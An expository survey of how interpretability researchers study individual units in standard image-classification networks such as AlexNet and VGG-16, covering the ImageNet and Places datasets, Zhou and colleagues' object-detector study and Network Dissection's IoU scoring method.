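# Standard Networks and Image Datasets in Studies of Individual Units

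## Networks, image collections and why they became standard

An image-classification network is a computer program that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tiger shark" or "kitchen". It computes these scores using layers of simple computing elements called units. A training procedure sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, by changing them a little at a time until the scores fit the labels of a large collection of example images. Engineers don't choose what the units in the middle of the network respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

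Studies of individual units follow the example of neurophysiology, where experimenters show pictures to an animal and record from one nerve cell at a time. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that artificial networks are easier to study because an experimenter can test every unit, and on far more images than an animal could be shown. Yet most studies have used the same few networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet and, less often, DenseNet) and the same two image collections, ImageNet for objects and Places for scenes. A claim about "units in neural networks" may therefore apply only to the 256 units of one AlexNet layer.

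### Layers, units and activation maps

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, is small enough to go through layer by layer. Its input is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a block of 363 weights that is 11 pixels high, 11 wide and three colours deep. The network lays a filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this at steps of four pixels across and down the image. The 3,025 results form a 55 × 55 grid, the filter's activation map for that image. High values mark where the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

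A layer that works this way is called a convolutional layer. Each filter produces a whole map, so it counts as one unit, and conv1 has 96 units. Researchers also call a unit a channel, a filter or a feature map, and sometimes a neuron. The later convolutional layers apply filters in the same way to the previous layer's activation maps. The number of units in a layer is its width. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with widths of 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256, for a total of 1,376 units. A pooling step follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. It keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and roughly halves the sides of the grid. By conv5, each map is 13 × 13.

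The top three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected. Each unit takes every value in the layer below as input and outputs one number per image instead of a map. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each, and fc8, the last layer, has 1,000, one for each category.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the image that can affect one value in its activation map. In conv1 that is the 11 × 11 pixels under the filter. Higher up it grows by a simple rule:

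new receptive field = old receptive field + (k − 1) × j

where k is the side of the filter or pooling window and j is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer below. Start from conv1, with a field of 11 and a distance of 4. Pooling gives 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 and doubles the distance to 8. Conv2 has 5 × 5 filters, so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51. Another pooling step brings 67 and a distance of 16, and the 3 × 3 filters of conv3, conv4 and conv5 then add 32 each: 99, 131, 163. One value in conv5 can therefore depend on a square of 163 × 163 pixels, just over half the area of the image. A conv1 unit has room for an edge or a patch of colour; a conv5 unit has room for a dog's head. The price is coarseness, because neighbouring values in the conv5 map stand 16 pixels apart, and anyone who wants to compare the map with the outline of an object must first enlarge it.

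### Five architectures

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) kept AlexNet's general plan but varied its depth and used 3 × 3 filters throughout. Two such layers in a row have a receptive field of 5 × 5, and three have one of 7 × 7, with fewer weights than a single layer of larger filters. With C input and output channels, three 3 × 3 layers need 27C² weights, while one 7 × 7 layer needs 49C². Their 16-layer version, VGG-16 (after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group), has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles after pooling until it reaches 512.

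GoogLeNet, which later papers also call InceptionV1, has a less regular structure. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), Szegedy, Liu and colleagues describe its building block, the Inception module, which applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling branch to the same input in parallel, then stacks the resulting maps into one output. In the last module the four branches supply 384, 384, 128 and 128 maps, which makes 1,024 units. Extra 1 × 1 layers reduce the number of maps that enter the larger filters, which saves computation. GoogLeNet averages each final map to one number and passes the averages straight to the classifier, so it has no counterpart to AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 and needs far fewer weights. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of architectures, puts GoogLeNet at 7 million parameters and AlexNet at 60 million; VGG-16 has 138 million.

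ResNet, introduced by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research in 2015, added shortcuts around blocks of layers. Each block computes a correction, which the network adds to the block's input. This made networks of 50 to 152 layers trainable. In DenseNet, introduced by Gao Huang and colleagues in 2016, each layer takes as input the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block. Both networks rely on batch normalization, introduced in 2015, which rescales each unit's output to a common mean and spread over the batch of images during training. Batch normalization also changes what researchers find when they score single units.

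| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Width at the last convolutional stage | Activation map there | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 256 | 13 × 13 | no |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 512 | 14 × 14 | no |
| GoogLeNet / InceptionV1 | 2014 | 22 | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | no |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 2015 | 50, 152 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | yes |
| DenseNet-161 | 2016 | 161 | 2,208 | 7 × 7 | yes |

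The table describes the original designs, with inputs of about 224 pixels a side. DenseNet's 2,208 maps are an accumulated total, of which the last convolution adds only 48. The same name can refer to different versions of a network. The AlexNet in torchvision, the model library that accompanies the PyTorch software, has convolutional layers of 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 units. Torchvision's GoogLeNet includes batch normalization, which the 1,024-unit original of 2014 predates. VGG-16 is available both with and without batch normalization.

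### ImageNet and Places

ImageNet is organised according to WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of concepts. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). When studies of units refer to ImageNet, they nearly always mean the smaller, fixed selection used in the yearly contest. It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class, and 50,000 validation images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk voted on whether each one showed the intended concept. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

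Two of the organisers' decisions affect what units can learn. In 2011 they removed categories that have no clear location in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach", which made the collection more about objects than places. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, nearly an eighth of all classes. Training on these classes therefore rewards units that distinguish one breed from another. The labelled objects also tend to be large, filling 35.8% of the image on average.

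The categories in Places are settings a person can be in. For *Places* (2016), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT took an existing list of scene categories, combined each name with 696 adjectives (such as "messy" and "desolate") and used search engines to find about 60 million candidate images. Mechanical Turk workers sorted these in several rounds. Between rounds, the team trained an AlexNet on the scenes labelled so far and ran it on the remaining 53 million images. For categories with too few examples, workers then checked the images it had classified with a confidence above 0.8. This added about 3 million images, so AlexNet's classifications partly determined which pictures later networks learned from.

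The full Places database has over 10 million images, but unit studies use two subsets. Places205, from 2014, has 2,448,873 training images in 205 scene classes, and Places365-Standard has 1,803,460 in 365 classes. Some sources give other totals for Places365, such as 1.6 million or the "over two million" of Gale and colleagues, but the figure of 1,803,460 comes from the dataset's makers and is the most reliable. As in ImageNet, each Places image has a single label, which names the scene but not the objects in it.

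### Training data and probe data

A network learns its weights from the images in its training dataset. Experimenters later show the trained network images from a probe dataset to see what its units respond to. The wording in papers does not always distinguish the two datasets, and a phrase like "units in ImageNet" can refer to either.

Researchers sometimes probe a network with the same images it was trained on. Gale and colleagues ran AlexNet on the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs from the 2012 contest, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and measured its units on those. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, uses a separate collection, Broden, with pixel-by-pixel labels. The choice of probe images matters because researchers can only credit a unit with a concept that the images contain and their labels name.

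Changing only the probe can change results a great deal, as *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) showed for whole networks. The study tested a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs with 42 kinds of object, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a rough sketch. The network correctly named 79% of the photographs, 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. Human participants did about as well on the drawings as on the photographs. The network's early and middle layers still arranged the objects in similar ways across the three types of picture, but its late layers did not. Conclusions about late layers, where most of the search for object units takes place, may therefore depend more on the probe than conclusions about early ones.

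A testbed is an architecture with a particular set of weights, together with the images used to probe it. Names such as "Places365-AlexNet" give only the architecture and the training data, and even that information can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues trained their AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on Places from scratch, but their Places365-ResNet began as an ImageNet network that they continued training on scenes, so any unit in it that responds to dogs could be left over from the ImageNet training.

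### Why researchers settled on them

These networks became widely known through the ImageNet contest, which ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class is missing from the program's five best guesses. In 2012 AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, had an error of 16.4%, while the next-best team had 26.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014.

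GoogLeNet won the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, and VGG came second with 7.32%. Later papers sometimes name VGG as the winner. Singer and colleagues, for example, write that VGG-16 won with a top-5 accuracy of 92.7%, which is VGG's second-place score. The mistake is understandable, because VGG did win the 2014 contest in locating a single object, with an error of 25.3% against GoogLeNet's 26.4%, and Simonyan and Zisserman also claim the better accuracy for a single network. GoogLeNet's winning result combined the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each image. A single GoogLeNet using one crop had an error of 10.07%, and researchers who study individual units examine a single network of this kind.

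It seems fairly safe to infer that AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet became standard because anyone could download them. Clarifai won in 2013 with 11.7%, but its network did not become a standard testbed. Downloading a trained network spared researchers the slow training, which took two to three weeks on four graphics processors for one VGG network. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models "to facilitate further research". Caffe, an open-source toolbox from Berkeley, came with a trained AlexNet, which Gale and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues also trained their Places networks in Caffe and put the weights online. PyTorch and torchvision later became the usual source of trained networks, and Singer and colleagues worked in PyTorch with what they call the standard pretrained VGG-16.

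Once a few studies existed, comparability with them became another reason to use the same networks. Gale and colleagues say that they concentrated on AlexNet "because many authors have studied the selectivity of single hidden units in this model". This was a good reason for their purpose, which was to find out whether different measures of selectivity (how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to others) agree. Earlier authors had applied different measures to different networks, so nobody could tell whether the measures or the networks accounted for the disagreements. But reusing the same network also makes the evidence narrow, since after many studies of AlexNet, another one adds little about networks that are built differently.

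For VGG-16, Singer and colleagues give two reasons: its "relative simplicity compared to deeper and more complex network architectures" and its "documented similarities to visual processing in the human brain". The simplicity is real. Each layer in VGG-16 reads only the layer before it, so a reader who knows the layer's number knows roughly how much processing has gone on. In GoogLeNet the four branches of a module differ in filter size, and in ResNet a block's output mixes new computation with its input. (Simplicity cannot be everything, given that InceptionV1 became the favourite of researchers who synthesise images for units and trace the connections between them.)

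The likeness between networks and the brain is a weaker argument for studying single units than it sounds. The parallel with anatomy is loose but easy to see. A filter repeated across the image resembles the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, which respond to a line at one angle, with similar cells for every location. Pooling resembles the complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The stronger claim of likeness rests on representational similarity analysis, in which researchers measure how differently a network and a brain area each respond to every pair of images, then correlate the two sets of differences. But as Gale and colleagues note, this method compares patterns over many units at once. Two systems can therefore match closely even if no unit in one resembles any cell in the other. The drawings that VGG-16 failed to recognise also show that the match with human vision has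 limits even for whole networks.

Many authors explain their choice less fully than this, or not at all. Zhou and colleagues say only that they chose "three popular CNN architectures" because such networks had performed well on ImageNet. When authors give no reason, they probably chose out of convenience and custom, but this is a guess.

### What researchers use now

Researchers still use the older networks. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask whether units that are easy to interpret in one system have counterparts in another. They use four vision models: VGG-19 (the 19-layer variant of VGG-16), ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-S/14. The main text does not explain why they chose these models, but it may be because all four are available pretrained.

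Two of the four are vision transformers. Instead of applying a stack of small filters, a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (16 pixels a side in ViT-B/16), turns each into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches in every layer. A unit's values over the patches still form a grid, 14 × 14 for a 224-pixel image, but its receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on, so the rule that gave 163 pixels for AlexNet's conv5 no longer applies. DINOv2 differs further from the older networks because it learned without labels. Zhou and Klindt list it among "ImageNet-trained" models, although Meta trained it on a much larger collection of 142 million images.

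One choice of four models does not prove a trend, but surveys suggest the same one. Among the related surveys listed in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), one from 2023 covers convolutional networks, and two, from 2023 and 2024, cover transformers. Wan and colleagues also judge that work on the inside of the recognition network, as opposed to its final features and classifier, is still at an early stage and mostly covers the top layers.

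## AlexNet trained on objects and on scenes

What a unit responds to depends on both its network's design and the images the network was trained on. To separate the two, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places205.

The scene network was the main interest because it is easier to say in advance what its units should respond to than it is for an object network. Eyes, nose and mouth are the named parts of a face, but a network could divide a face in many other ways and recognise it just as well. Scenes consist of things that people already have words for, such as the bed, lamp and cabinet in a bedroom. If a unit in the Places network responds to beds, the network has learned to pick them out without labels for them.

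### Two networks with one design

For objects, the team used the AlexNet that came with Caffe, which was trained on ImageNet. For scenes, they used a network that Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues described in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (2014) and trained on Places for about six days on one graphics processor. The ImageNet network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its highest-scoring class is correct, is 57.4% in the published version of the study (an earlier version gives 63%). The Places network's top-1 accuracy is 50.0%.

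These two figures are not comparable, since choosing among 1,000 objects is a different task from choosing among 205 scenes. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 fc7 outputs of each network to classify images from other collections. On SUN397, an older collection of scenes, accuracy was 54.3% with the Places network's outputs and 42.6% with the ImageNet network's. On Caltech256, a collection of objects, it was 45.6% with the Places network's outputs and 67.2% with the ImageNet network's. If one network had done better on both collections, any difference between their units might only reflect that it was better trained.

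Because the two networks have the same design, differences between their units cannot come from the number or arrangement of layers. They can still come from several properties of the training data, not only its subject. Places205 has about twice as many images as ImageNet in a fifth as many classes, and each class has at least 5,000 images, nearly four times as many as the largest ImageNet class. The Places images are also more varied. Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of images from Places, ImageNet and SUN, all showing the same type of scene, and picked the most similar pair. They chose a Places pair 17% of the time and an ImageNet pair 33% of the time. Testing whether the subject alone matters would require training on object and scene collections with the same number of images and classes.

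### Where the two networks begin to differ

Zhou and colleagues ran both networks on the same probe dataset, about 100,000 test images from ImageNet and 108,000 scenes from SUN. For each layer, they found the 100 images that produced the highest total activation. ImageNet images make up 48% of the dataset, so about 48 should appear in the top 100 if a layer responds equally to both kinds of image. At pool2 (the pooled output of conv2), the top 100 included 55 ImageNet images for the ImageNet network and 47 for the Places network, which is hardly a difference with only 100 images. A clear gap appeared at conv4, and by fc7 the counts were 78 and 24.

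However, the point at which the networks separate depends on the measure. For each unit, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues averaged the 100 images that activated it most strongly, and they found many differences between the networks from pool2 onward. In higher layers, the averages for the ImageNet network looked like blobs in the middle of the picture, while many of those for the Places network looked like landscapes. A total over a whole layer can hide such differences between units. The first layers match, since conv1 has filters for edges and opposed colours in both networks, but the evidence for pool2 is mixed.

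### Measuring receptive fields by occlusion

Before studying what a unit responds to, the team measured which part of an image affects it. The rule in the previous section gives only an upper limit on the width of that part, 163 pixels for conv5 and 195 for pool5 (the same 256 units after a final pooling step). Much of the area within that limit may not affect the unit.

To measure the area that a unit actually uses, the team first selected the probe images that activated it most. They made copies of each image and covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. An image 227 pixels wide allows 73 positions in each direction, or roughly 5,000 copies per image. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed from its value for the intact image. A large change meant that the patch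 had covered something the unit relied on, so the changes together formed a map of the important places in that image. Finally, the team centred each map on the position of the unit's strongest activation and averaged the maps.

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
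| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At pool5, the measured receptive field covers only about a seventh of the theoretical area. This is partly because a pixel near the centre of the field reaches the unit through many overlapping filter positions, while a pixel at the edge reaches it through very few. The measured fields are almost the same width in both networks, so their pool5 units cover about the same amount of the image.

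The method probably underestimates the size of some receptive fields. If a unit responds to a texture that fills half the picture, covering one small patch leaves most of the texture visible, and the activation hardly drops. The measured size should be more accurate for a unit that responds to a single compact object, such as a lamp.

### Labels from Mechanical Turk

The team used the measured field and the activation map to cut out the region that had activated a unit in each of its top 60 images, then showed these regions to workers on Mechanical Turk. A worker wrote down what the regions had in common ("car", "blue", "vertical lines"), marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the label to one of six groups. In the published version, the groups are simple elements and colours; textures or materials; regions or surfaces; object parts; objects; and scenes. The team also mixed in three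 images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker who did not reject them could not submit the answer.

The share of the 60 images that fit the label is the unit's precision:

precision = images that fit the label / 60

A unit needed a precision of 75%, or 45 images out of 60, to count as a detector. Zhou's slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, include examples from pool5. Unit 76 ("ocean") has a precision of 93%, unit 13 ("lamps") 84%, and unit 77 ("legs") 96%. Unit 112 ("pool table") falls short at 70%, as does unit 22 ("dinner table"), reproduced in Hays's lecture *Convolutional Neural Networks* with a precision of 60%. The worker had classed "dinner table" as a scene rather than an object, so the boundaries between the groups were partly subjective.

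Human labels had an advantage in 2014 because no dataset had labels for everything from edges to scenes. A person can also recognise a pattern that no dataset would list, such as the top two-thirds of a face. But precision is measured on only the top 60 images, which are 0.03% of the probe dataset. A lamp detector can have a precision of 100% and still miss most lamps, or respond fairly strongly to many other things. Gale and colleagues later criticised the measure on these grounds.

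Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), gives two examples of how top images can mislead. People labelled one conv4 unit in a Places network "windows", but an automatic comparison with labelled images matched it to a chequered texture. A weighted combination of units seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked highly consistent, but the match was weaker over the whole dataset.

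The networks are also harder to compare because workers did not see the same images for both. The probe images were the same, but each unit had its own top 60. From conv4 on, the ImageNet network responded more strongly to photographs of objects, and the Places network to scenes. Workers may therefore have labelled many of the ImageNet units from close-ups and many of the Places units from wide views. A region cut from a close-up of a dog is likely to show a head or a leg, whereas one cut from a photograph of a room can show a whole lamp.

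### Objects in one network, more parts in the other

In both networks, most labels in pool1 and pool2 were for simple patterns, colours or textures, and objects and scenes became more common in conv4 and pool5. In those later layers, the Places network had more units for objects and scenes, and the ImageNet network had more for parts of objects. Zhou and colleagues describe the same contrast in their 2016 paper on the full Places database, with units for the heads of dogs and people in the ImageNet network and for beds, chairs and buildings in the Places network.

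The Places network had 15 pool5 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size of the figures they responded to or in what the people were doing. The largest group in the ImageNet network was dogs, with 15 units. An earlier version of the study gives 23, but that count includes units for parts of dogs.

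Zhou reports that, in total, 151 of 256 pool5 units in the Places network detect objects, compared with 59 of 256 in the ImageNet network. In the 2014 study, 115 of the Places units do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but the Places network has more than twice as many object units on either count. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that the 115 units represent scenes by texture or by parts.

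The network trained to classify objects has fewer object units than the network trained on scenes without object labels, perhaps because each learned the parts of whatever it had to classify. Beds, chairs and buildings are objects, but the 2016 paper also calls them "scene parts". The dog units fit this explanation less well, since they respond to whole dogs. But ImageNet has many dog breeds among its classes, so a unit for dogs in general helps with many classes without being enough to identify any one of them, much as a unit for beds helps with both bedrooms and hotel rooms.

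Object size could be another cause. On a 227-pixel image, the average labelled object in ImageNet would fill a square about 136 pixels wide. The measured receptive field of a pool5 unit is only about 70 pixels wide, so it covers only part of such an object. Objects in scenes are often smaller and fit inside it. If this is right, training on ImageNet photographs with smaller objects should produce more units that respond to whole objects, even with the same labels.

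The study used one training run for each dataset. Because training starts from random weights, a second run on the same images would produce different units. Another random start probably would not close a gap of more than 80 units out of 256. Smaller counts, such as the six lamp units, could easily change, and only repeated runs would show by how much. The study also used a single architecture, so it could not show whether deeper networks differ in the same way. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took up that question with VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet.

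### Why some objects get units and others do not

An experiment on whole images gave the team a first hint about which objects matter. They took scenes that the Places network classified correctly and removed one segment at a time, each time choosing the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the scene. The segments left just before that point were roughly the minimum the network needed to classify the scene correctly.

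One version of this experiment used SUN images in which people had outlined and named the objects. The bed survived in 87% of the reduced bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, bookcases and books both survived in 96% of cases, and in art galleries paintings survived in 81%. The method removes segments greedily, so a different order might leave different segments, but the difference between beds and walls is large.

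Next, Zhou and colleagues tried to explain why some objects had more units than others. They used 8,220 fully annotated SUN images that came from the same 205 scene categories but were not in Places, and matched the workers' labels to SUN's object names by hand. They first considered whether the network has the most units for the objects that appear most often in its training images. The correlation between an object's frequency in SUN and its number of pool5 units was 0.54.

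The other possibility was that more units detect the objects that are most useful for telling scenes apart. To test this, the team measured how well each object alone identifies each scene category, then counted the categories for which each object came out best. The correlation between this count and the number of units detecting the object was 0.84. Squaring the two correlations shows that frequency alone accounts for about 29% of the variation and usefulness alone for about 71%. The result agrees with the reduced bedrooms. Almost every indoor scene has walls, so a wall does little to distinguish a bedroom from an office.

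Usefulness is a better explanation than frequency, though the correlations do not prove it. The two explanations overlap because frequent objects have more chances to be useful. A few objects with many units, such as buildings, may also strongly influence the result. Repeating the calculation for the ImageNet network, which never had to tell scenes apart, would be a good control. If its number of units per object also correlated with usefulness for scenes, the correlation of 0.84 would reflect something other than the scene task, perhaps that some objects are easier to detect.

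The team also used the SUN annotations for a test that did not depend on the top 60 images. They compared the regions where a unit was active with the outlines of the object it was supposed to detect, and measured both precision and recall, the share of those objects that the unit detected. They report very high performance for many units. This is better evidence that a unit is a detector than precision on its top images, because it also counts the objects the unit misses, but the test covered only the kinds of scenes the network was trained on.

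The workers labelled 992 units across four layers of each network. At 60 images per unit, that came to about 119,000 image regions for two small networks. Zhou later called manual annotation "not scalable" and replaced the workers with images whose objects, parts and textures already had labels.

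## Network Dissection: scoring units against labelled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels units automatically, using outlines that people had already drawn in tens of thousands of published photographs. Its program compares a unit's activation map with the outlines for every concept, names the unit after the concept that fits best, and scores the fit. A longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), adds experiments and a discussion of the method's biases.

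### Broden

Network Dissection merged five collections of labelled images into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), which has 63,305 images. The collections were ADE20K, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program generated the colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
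|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | generated | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376, but Broden has only 1,197 different concepts. The extra 179 are probably words that appear in two categories, for instance because a thing is labelled as an object in one collection and as a part in another.

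Every concept corresponds to an English word. The team merged synonyms across the five collections, ignored words for position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped any label with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. A black pixel that Pascal-Part calls "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

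Merging gives each concept more examples but removes distinctions that a unit might make. The program scores a unit that responds only to the front legs of cats against all legs, including those of horses and perhaps tables. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, so a unit that was active over a quarter of every bathroom photograph and nowhere else would score only 0.25 for "bathroom".

### From activation map to label

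The program treats each unit as if its job were to mark the pixels that belong to a concept. For unit k, it works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x). In AlexNet's conv5, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 values, so the whole dataset gives about 10.7 million.
2. Choose the threshold T_k so that only 0.5% of these values lie above it: P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. In conv5 that leaves about 53,500 values, fewer than one per image on average.
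3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring grid values with a smooth transition. Each grid value goes at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Select all pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels are the unit's mask, M_k(x).
5. Compare the mask with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c, and compute the intersection over union across the dataset:

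IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Count the unit as a detector of c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Each unit has its own threshold, so large activations alone don't give a unit a higher score. The program adds up the overlaps and the unions separately over all images, then divides the total overlap by the total union, so images in which the unit or the concept covers a large area affect the score more.

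The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. A photograph from the textures collection may show a table that nobody has outlined. Without this rule, a table unit would lose points for correctly responding to it. The rule doesn't help when an annotator has labelled some objects in an image but overlooked others.

Network Dissection scores a whole layer by counting its unique detectors, the number of different concepts with at least one detector. This number can be much lower than the total number of detectors. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports 81 object detectors for 40 different objects in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places.

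The method doesn't require further training of the network or new human labels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code from the same MIT laboratory, takes about 20 minutes for an 18-layer ResNet and two hours for DenseNet-161. Its results differ slightly from the original program's because it enlarges the maps differently, so small differences between published counts may come from the software.

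### What a score above 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000, and they overlap in 200. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 200 = 3,800 pixels, and the IoU is 200 / 3,800 = 0.053. The unit counts as a detector, though only 20% of its mask lies on the concept and the mask covers less than 7% of the concept's pixels.

The threshold of 0.04 seems low, but a comparison with chance makes it look more reasonable. If the 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of all pixels, the concept covers 1.5% of them, and a randomly placed mask of the same size would overlap with it in about 15 pixels instead of 200. For a random mask of this size, the expected IoU is below 0.005 whatever the size of the concept, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what chance would give. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique of the idea that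 single units stand for concepts, calls the threshold surprisingly low and objects that the team gave no reason for it.

The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is. The program tries 1,197 concepts for each unit and keeps the best match, so a unit unrelated to any of them has many chances to score well. Masks also consist of connected patches, so accidental overlaps vary more than they would for scattered pixels.

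A bigger problem is that the same threshold is strict for some concepts and lenient for others. Let m be the share of pixels in the mask and c the share that the concept covers. If the concept is larger than the mask, the best possible result is a mask that lies entirely inside the concept. The overlap is then m, the union is c, and

highest possible IoU = m / c

If every pixel in a unit's mask lies on the concept, the intersection over union is m/c, where m is the share of all pixels in the mask and c is the share covered by the concept. With m = 0.005, this is above 0.04 only if c is below 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125, so a unit cannot reach the 0.04 threshold for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. For smaller concepts, the share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 is 0.04 × (1 + c/m) / 1.04.

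| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1.5% | 0.33 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

A detector of a small object can thus have more than 90% of its mask outside the object, while a detector of something that covers 5% of all pixels must have almost half of its mask inside what it detects.

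These figures assume that a unit's mask covers the same share of the evaluated images as of the whole dataset. The threshold fixes that share at about 0.5% over all of Broden, but each score uses only the images with labels from the concept's category. If a unit is more active in those images, its mask covers a larger share of them and the ceiling rises. Texture images, for example, make up roughly a tenth of Broden. A unit with half its mask in them would cover about 2.4% of their pixels and could count as a detector for a texture that covered up to 60% of them.

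For colours the assumption holds well, since every pixel has a colour label. With eleven colours, the average share is 9.1%, so even a perfect detector of an average colour would score only 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels cannot have a detector. This may partly explain why Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection* reports many object and texture detectors in conv5 of a Places AlexNet but only one colour detector.

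The size of the concept also matters for judging high scores, because the same score can come from an excellent detector or a mediocre one. The example units on the project page, from networks trained on Places365, have IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293. The 2023 critique takes the highest of these to mean that the unit and the concept match "only to 30%". But 0.293 is the best possible IoU for a concept that covers 1.7% of the pixels, while for a concept that covers 0.5%, it would mean that 45% of the unit's mask overlapped the concept.

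The critique also states that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, pass the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' count of 858 object detectors in an ImageNet ResNet whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 units.

### Changing the activation threshold

The 0.5% in step 2 is also a choice, and Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% for conv5 of the Places AlexNet. The program identified fewer objects with a smaller share and labelled more units as detectors of colours, textures and large regions with a larger share. For example, with a larger share it labelled two units as detectors of "brown", although one responds most strongly to paintings and the other to horses.

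The team argues that a tight threshold shows what a unit responds to most specifically. Both units respond to brown things in general, but most strongly to paintings or horses. This is plausible, but the ceiling on scores would cause a similar shift by itself. When the mask covers 4% of the pixels instead of 0.5%, the highest possible score for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44, so a colour can outscore an object and become the top label. The label "horse" therefore describes the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and a different label may fit the rest.

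Raising the IoU threshold leaves fewer detectors in every network, but Bau and colleagues report that the networks stay in the same order. This supports comparisons between networks that use the same settings, but not statements such as "a third of the units detect objects", because the fraction depends on the settings. *Shape or Texture* (2021) gives the choice of Network Dissection's two thresholds as one reason why the method's absolute numbers are incompatible with those from another way of counting texture units.

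### Comparison with human descriptions

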